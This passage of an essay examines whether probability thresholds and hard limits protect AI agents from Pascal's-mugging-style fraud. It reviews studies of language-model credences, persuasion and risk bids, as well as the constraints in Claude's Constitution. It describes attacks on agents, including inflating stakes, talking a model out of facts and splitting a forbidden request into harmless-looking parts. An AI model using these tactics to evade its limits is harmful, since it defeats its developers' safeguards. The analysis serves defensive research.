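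Philosophers have suggested several grounds for the principle. Some hold that groups have reasons to act, which give each member a reason to do their part. Others say that an operator can help to stop the asteroid without being the one who makes the difference, as long as the result is still open and depends on how many people act. A rule-consequentialist favors the rule that has the best results when people accept it, and "fire at the asteroid" is clearly a better rule than "don't bother". Evidential decision theory judges an act by what one would expect to happen given that one does it. It supports a similar conclusion if one operator's choice is good evidence of what the others will do, but not if the operators think in very different ways.

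All of these leave open exactly whose choices to include. Kosonen asks whether small children, animals, aliens and AI systems count. If only people on Earth count, they may end up in the same conflict with agents elsewhere. Suppose an asteroid is heading for each of a huge number of inhabited planets, and each planet has one defence system with a tiny chance of success. If every planet fires, some will probably survive, but if each considers only its own chance, none will fire and none will survive. Including all the planets avoids this, but then whether we should fire depends on how many distant civilisations face the same choice, which we have no way of knowing. If the universe contains enough agents, there may also be hardly any tiny chances that we can ignore.

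It is also unclear whether an operator needs to know only that ten million systems exist, or also that enough of the other operators will fire. Kosonen doesn't settle these questions, but poses a dilemma for defenders of thresholds. If collective difference-making is plausible, thresholds give no general reason to dismiss work on existential risk, because many donors together have a real chance of helping. If it is implausible, following a threshold means letting the asteroid hit.

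The dominance theory avoids the original asteroid problem without any special principle if the cost of firing is low enough. With a background range of 10⁹ lives and ten billion people at risk, Tarsney's approximate formula implies that an operator who expects nobody else to fire must fire at any cost below about 500 lives. If everyone else will fire, the extra shot matters only in the 0.7 per cent of cases where all the others miss, and the operator must still fire if the cost is less than about three lives.

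## Whether these rules can protect an AI system

The charity agent in the earlier sections is an idealised program that has an exact credence of 10⁻¹⁰ and applies its rule without mistakes. Most AI agents that now handle money and messages run on language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it. These models don't come with exact credences. A rule that protects the idealised agent could fail in a real one because the rule is unsuitable or because the model can't supply the inputs it needs.

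### A threshold set by the agent's own reliability

The most direct proposal comes from Razdan, in *Bounding the Long Tail*, a paper from January 2026. Razdan treats Pascal's mugging as an attack on software. The attack costs nothing, because the attacker never has to pay the reward he promises. The paper recommends three rules for designers:

- **Screening:** before calculating anything, the agent discards every outcome whose probability is below a threshold.
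- **A limit on value:** if the agent's goal has a natural maximum, the designer builds it in. Razdan calls this optional.
- **A prior for deception:** the agent keeps an estimate of how likely an offer is to be malicious, and updates it with experience.

To avoid an arbitrary threshold, Razdan proposes setting it at least as high as the probability that the agent's own reasoning or perception has failed altogether, for example through a hardware fault, corrupted software or deception. Engineers could estimate this probability from failure rates, and Razdan suggests that it might be 10⁻¹⁰ or less for a well-designed system. This is better than a threshold that depends on taste, and a mugger can't change it by naming larger stakes. But the paper reports no experiment, and Razdan leaves testing different thresholds in simulations with deceptive actors to future work.

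One difficulty is that a more reliable agent gets a lower threshold. If the charity agent's reasoning fails once in 10¹² cases, its threshold could be 10⁻¹², and it would then count the stranger's threat and pay. Razdan allows designers to add a safety margin, but then the margin sets the threshold and somebody has to justify it. Committees have the same problem. Suppose three independent agents each fail once in a million cases. Alone, each has a threshold of 10⁻⁶ and refuses. The chance that at least two of them fail together is about 3 × 10⁻¹², so a committee that decided by majority could use that lower threshold, and it would pay. Razdan presents the lower threshold as a benefit of committees because it lets them consider smaller chances safely, but it also exposes them to the stranger's threat.

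The threshold also depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Razdan's list includes malicious deception, and attempts to deceive language models succeed far more often than once in ten billion tries. If a system fell for one lie in 100, its threshold would be 1 per cent, and it would ignore a one in 200 chance that a medicine would kill a patient.

### Whether evidence can revive a discarded claim

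Razdan's main argument for ignoring anything less likely than a general failure is that "no amount of data" can make such a hypothesis more probable than the failure, because a failure could explain the same data. The idea comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. We can check it with Bayes' rule, writing H for the hypothesis and F for the failure:

P(H given the data) ÷ P(F given the data) = [P(H) ÷ P(F)] × [P(data given H) ÷ P(data given F)]

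If H starts out less likely than F, it stays less likely only when F predicts the data almost as well as H does, and usually F doesn't. Suppose that a lottery draws a random 12-digit number, so each number has a 10⁻¹² chance of winning, a hundredth of the 10⁻¹⁰ chance that the agent's perception has failed. The agent reads the winning number on the official website. If that number won, the agent was almost certain to read it. If the agent's perception had failed, it might have read any of a trillion numbers, so the chance of reading that one was about 10⁻¹². It is now ten billion times as probable that the number won as that the agent's perception failed, yet an agent that followed Razdan's argument could never learn which number had won.

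The claim is more plausible when somebody may be lying, because a forger can produce whatever evidence fits the story. Suppose the threat has a prior probability of 10⁻¹² and a failure has a prior probability of 10⁻¹⁰. Both predict the evidence perfectly, and the evidence rules out everything else. As Razdan says, the threat is still only a hundredth as likely as the failure. But its probability has risen to about 1 per cent, far above the agent's threshold of 10⁻¹⁰, so the agent no longer ignores it. To keep ignoring the threat, the agent would have to raise its threshold along with the probability of failure, which is now 99 per cent, and it would then ignore almost everything.

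Razdan adds that an agent which takes such unlikely hypotheses seriously must take its own failure even more seriously, which would undermine its confidence in any decision. This doesn't follow, just as a pilot who may be more likely to faint during a flight than to meet a particular engine fault should still check the engine. If the options would be equally good after a failure, a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of failing reduces the better option's expected advantage by only one part in ten billion.

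The prior for deception is the most useful of the three rules because it lowers the credence itself, but experience alone lowers it slowly. If an agent has seen n messages of a certain kind and all were frauds, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate, gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next is genuine. After 10,000 frauds the estimate is about one in 10,000, which is still above a threshold of 10⁻⁶, so a threat to 10¹⁵ people means 10¹¹ expected deaths. The agent would need to see about a million frauds to reach that threshold and ten billion to reach 10⁻¹⁰. The rest of its doubt has to come from knowledge about the world, such as the fact that nobody is known to have the power to kill so many people.

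Razdan also suggests that the prior could adjust the threshold where deception is common. If that means raising the threshold, an attacker could get the agent to ignore a real danger by first sending it many fake threats. It is safer to leave the threshold alone and lower the agent's credence in that kind of message.

The limit on value is only a partial backup. With a limit of 10¹⁰ deaths, a credence of 10⁻¹⁰ gives one expected death, and the agent gains nothing by paying. But at a credence of 1 per cent, the same limit allows 100 million expected deaths. Razdan also objects to requiring a limit, partly because a reward might extend the limit itself, for example by giving the agent more computing power.

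### Getting a credence from a language model

A threshold can remove a claim only if the agent has a credence in that claim. The credence should also stay the same when somebody rewords the claim, and it should not come from the person making it. Tests from 2026 show that language models only partly meet these conditions.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, point out that a language model has no single probability for an answer. One can measure the probability that its next word is "yes", or ask it to write down a number. They took 160 items, each with exactly one of three labels, and asked the model Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied and whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to one, but the total differed from one by an average of 0.29 with the first method and 0.12 with the second. With the first method, the model answered "no" to both questions in 196 of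 480 pairs.

Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. Its totals were off by only 0.064. But its answers move in steps of 0.01, and they cite a finding by Rafe and Das that it never returned zero in 2.4 million answers. An agent that took its credences straight from Jev would give the stranger's threat at least a 1 per cent chance, which means at least 10¹³ expected deaths, and a threshold of 10⁻⁶ would never remove anything.

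Such an agent could reach a lower probability by splitting the question into smaller ones. Suppose it asks whether the sender is who he claims to be, whether he has the power to kill if so, and whether payment would then stop him. If the model gives each a probability of 1 per cent, the product is one in a million. With five such questions, it is one in ten billion. Whether the threshold applies then depends on how many questions the agent happened to ask.

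Two studies measured how consistent models' answers to related questions are. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models records from which they had to infer a hidden fact, such as whether a news source was careful. Potash asked for the probability of an event directly, and also for the component probabilities from which it can be calculated. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two results differed by less than two percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro were substantially inconsistent, even when Potash reworded the questions. Answers with larger gaps tended to be less accurate, so a designer could use the gap as a warning sign without knowing the right answer.

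In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 related events in the stock market. For each model, they calculated the profit per dollar staked that a bettor could guarantee by betting against its answers. At least one of the model's probabilities must be off by at least this much. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, to 0.2 for Mistral Small 3.2. When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions at once, the inconsistency almost disappeared, which suggests that designers can reduce it.

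The better results are encouraging for ordinary decisions but provide little evidence about thresholds. Potash used only questions whose answers lay between 10 and 90 per cent, and Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, so the smallest answer above zero was one in 10,000. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, had 19 models turn phrases such as "very unlikely" into whole numbers from 0 to 100. An error of 0.002 hardly matters to a forecast of 40 per cent, but it is 2,000 times a threshold of one in a million. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, for every model and subject, at most 0.206 per cent of the pairs tested were exactly coherent. This is weaker evidence of incoherence than it seems, because the test allowed an error of only 10⁻⁸.

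*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that models' predictions don't reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones. It covers some very small models, such as Pythia 70M, so current systems may do better. A model can also calculate tiny probabilities, for example by multiplying the known failure rates of three safety valves. The stranger's threat is harder to assess because there are no failure rates to multiply.

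### When the claimant influences the number

The stranger wants the agent to adopt his estimate, and irrelevant remarks can change a model's probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar tested this on a single model by adding short notes to their questions that should have made no difference. A note from a user who admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70 per cent caused one of the largest increases in incoherence. Even a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70 per cent caused a significant increase. They measured coherence, not how far the forecasts moved towards 70, so the result doesn't show that the model adopted the user's figure.

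A determined user can sometimes talk a model out of a well-established fact without giving it any evidence. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried this in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, and some models accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the user argued that friends must trust each other. Models from February 2026 held out longer than those from October 2025, but not always. The researchers looked for arguments that worked and did not measure how often another user would find one. Still, a threshold gives no protection if conversation alone can raise the agent's credence from 10⁻¹⁰ to 1 per cent.

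Real evidence should change the credence, but studies of whether models update correctly have found mixed results. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested five models on pairs of questions, one with stronger evidence than the other, and between 28 and 33 per cent of the answers moved in the wrong direction. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave models testimony from historical trials. The larger models' beliefs about guilt moved roughly as Bayes' rule requires, though the order of the testimony had some effect.

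As a precaution, a separate program could estimate the credence from a neutral summary, such as "an unknown sender asks for money to prevent deaths", that leaves out the sender's story and numbers. An agent that follows expected value would then repeat the mistake of Bostrom's Pascal, who gave his credence before he heard the reward. The precaution suits a threshold agent, because the size of the reward makes no difference once the credence is below the threshold.

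### Low bids in the St Petersburg game

A model might act cautiously without any explicit threshold. In June 2026, Huang, Chen and colleagues tested this with the St Petersburg game in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*. They asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play, with only a number as the answer. They ran each question ten times at a setting that makes answers nearly repeatable and 30 times at one that allows more variation, and took each model's median answer.

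Nearly all the bids were finite and low, like people's bids. The researchers then capped the game at 20 tosses, which gives it an expected value of exactly $21. The table compares the models' bids with those of two idealised agents, one that maximises expected value and one that ignores chances below Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000.

| Player | Full game | Game that stops after 20 tosses |
|---|---|---|
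| Expected value | No limit | $21 |
| Threshold of one in 10,000 | $13 | $13 |
| Models, nearly repeatable answers | Median $20 | $21 for 25 of 28 models |
| Models, more varied answers | Median $10 | $21 for 26 of 28 models |

The full game never pays less than the shortened one and sometimes pays more. A model that bids $10 for the full game and $21 for the shortened one offers more for the worse game, which breaks the dominance principle that nearly everyone accepts. An agent with a real threshold would bid the same for both, because the 20-toss limit affects only outcomes that it already ignores. The low bids therefore don't show that the models discount small chances. The models may have learned that $10 or $20 is a normal answer to a famous puzzle, and they calculated the expected value when the shortened game made it finite.

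In another version, the researchers told the models that they had $100 or $10,000, and 13 of the 28 bid nearly all of it. This matters for an agent that manages money, because it usually knows its balance. Starting the question with "Imagine you are a human" lowered some bids, but 73 of 112 response patterns stayed the same. Training models to follow instructions lowered bids in 25 of 48 comparisons, but only 10 of 42 patterns became more like people's.

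Huang and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning for most of the models, and a model that could reason first might detect the inconsistency. They also compared the models with earlier findings about people instead of asking human volunteers the same questions.

### No published test of the mugging itself

Nobody appears to have published a test of how language models respond to an unsupported claim of astronomical stakes. The nearest work uses trolley problems, in which someone must choose which of two groups to save. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) found that more capable models relied more on duties when the groups were the same size and more on consequences when one group was larger. But the models had to accept the numbers as true, so the study did not test whether they would doubt a mugger's numbers, which is what determines whether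 the mugger succeeds.

A useful test would be to send an agent the same message several times, raising the number of lives at stake from 1,000 to 10¹⁵ and beyond, and record the credence it states and the money it sends. If the payments rose with the number while the evidence stayed the same, the stranger could exploit the agent. If the payments stayed at zero, the next step would be to reword the message or split the claim into parts. Without such tests, nobody knows whether current models are at risk from a mugger. They might refuse because they have read about Pascal's mugging, but they might not recognise a version that mentions a brewery and a vaccine.

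### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

Suppose that a designer solves all of these problems and gives an agent a reliable threshold of 10⁻⁶. The threshold still won't protect the agent from believable lies, which most successful frauds rely on. If the agent assigns a 1 per cent probability to a threat to 10¹⁵ people, the expected toll is 10¹³ deaths, and the agent pays. The stranger doesn't even need astronomical numbers. If he says that 1,000 people will die, the same probability gives ten expected deaths, which is more than the one life that the money would save.

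The threshold also ignores real faults that are rare in any one case. Suppose that an AI system has a fault with a chance of 10⁻⁷ per request of causing somebody's death, and that it answers a billion requests:

10⁹ × 10⁻⁷ = 100 deaths

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that large-scale use can turn unlikely events into eventual certainties. If the requests are independent, the chance that the fault never occurs is about one in 10⁴³. But an agent that judges each request separately will spend nothing on prevention, because the chance of the fault in any one request is a tenth of the agent's threshold. At Adler's figure of $6 million for a statistical life, a check that removed the fault would be worth up to 60 cents per request.

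No single threshold corrects both errors, because it would have to be above 10⁻² to exclude the lie and below 10⁻⁷ to include the fault. A threshold sorts claims by probability alone, and the agent considers the claim it ought to reject 100,000 times as probable as the danger it ought to take seriously. Better evidence about the sender would fix the first error, but most of the protection would then come from a more accurate credence rather than from the threshold.

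The developer can correct the second error more easily than the agent can. An agent handling one request doesn't see the other 999,999,999, but the company that runs the service does, and it can require the check on every request.

### What the dominance theory adds

Razdan rejects dominance as a defence because neither paying nor refusing is better in every possible case, so an agent that fell back on expected value would still pay. The objection applies to the older form of the principle, which compares options case by case, but not to Tarsney's theory, which never falls back on expected value.

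The theory handles the billion requests well. The stakes of each request are tiny compared with any realistic background uncertainty, so the theorems imply that the theory's requirements are almost identical to those of expected value. The system must run a check whose burden is equivalent to less than 10⁻⁷ of a life, even though the chance is small.

The theory doesn't help against the plausible lie. By the approximate formula, an agent may refuse to give up one life at a credence of 1 per cent only if its background uncertainty has an interquartile range below about 100 lives. An agent that cares about even one large city is more uncertain than that, so it must give up the life.

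For the original demand, with a credence of 10⁻¹⁰ and a range of 10⁹ lives, the theory permits the agent to refuse but does not require it to. What the agent does will then depend on its training, the wording of the message or chance, and the stranger controls the wording. If the designer added a rule to keep the money whenever the theory permits it, the protection would come from that rule, and it would still depend on the agent's estimate of how uncertain the universe is. The theory is also harder to apply than a threshold, because the agent needs a whole distribution of outcomes for each option, and models already have trouble with single probabilities.

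### Limits on acts instead of probabilities

For the most dangerous requests, developers of the leading models have instead ruled out certain acts altogether. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It relies mostly on judgement but includes a few "hard constraints". For example, Claude must never provide meaningful assistance with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic explains that such rules make a model's behaviour easier to predict and test. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes another of the company's reasons, its worry that its efforts to give Claude good enough values will fail.

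OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has "red-line principles", one of which forbids using its models to help cause the most serious harms, including violence. These principles are the company's commitments about how it will allow people to use its models in all deployments, whereas Anthropic's limits are rules about what the model itself must not do. The current version of Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* applies to its general-access models, and the company says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

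A limit on acts removes the advantage Bostrom's mugger gained by naming his reward last. The developer weighs the costs and benefits before any stranger appears, using its own estimates rather than the stranger's. A person who asks for help with a weapon and promises to save 10¹⁵ lives in return gets the same refusal as one who promises nothing. The model doesn't have to estimate how likely the promise is to be true, which helps because models' estimates of small probabilities are so unreliable.

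Always refusing does harm when a claim is true. If the promise to save 10¹⁵ people were genuine, refusing would let all of them die, and no amount of evidence would change the answer. Anthropic accepts that bright lines can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. Whether they are still worth having depends on how often claims are true and how much harm the false ones do. Suppose that a million people ask for help with a dangerous pathogen, that one of them would use it to save 10,000 lives, and that ten would each kill 10,000. Always refusing loses 10,000 lives, while always helping saves them but causes 100,000 deaths. If there were instead ten rescuers and one attacker, always refusing would lose 90,000 more lives than always helping. Nobody knows the real figures, but for weapons of mass destruction it is reasonable to expect attackers to gain more from a model's help than rescuers, who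 usually have laboratories and colleagues to turn to.

Some uncertainty remains even with a fixed limit, because the model has to recognise the forbidden act. Answering almost any biology question has a tiny chance of helping an attacker, and a model that refused on any chance would be useless to doctors. So the developer still has to choose how confident the model must be before the limit applies, and an attacker can try to stay below that level by splitting a request into harmless-looking parts. The model also has to keep to the limit under pressure, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document's ideals.

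These limits wouldn't protect the charity's money, because sending a payment isn't a forbidden harm. The charity would need its own limit, which it could put in the payment software instead of the model, for example by blocking any transfer to an unknown recipient until a person approves it. Such a block works whatever the agent believes, but it can also do harm. Suppose that 20 strangers send urgent appeals, each asking for enough money to save one life elsewhere, and that one appeal is genuine and prompt payment would save 100 people. Paying all 20 would save 80 more lives than refusing them all. If a person can check each appeal in time, the charity can pay only the genuine one and save 99 more lives than by refusing them all. If the check takes too long, the 100 people die because of the same delay that protected the charity from the other 19 senders.
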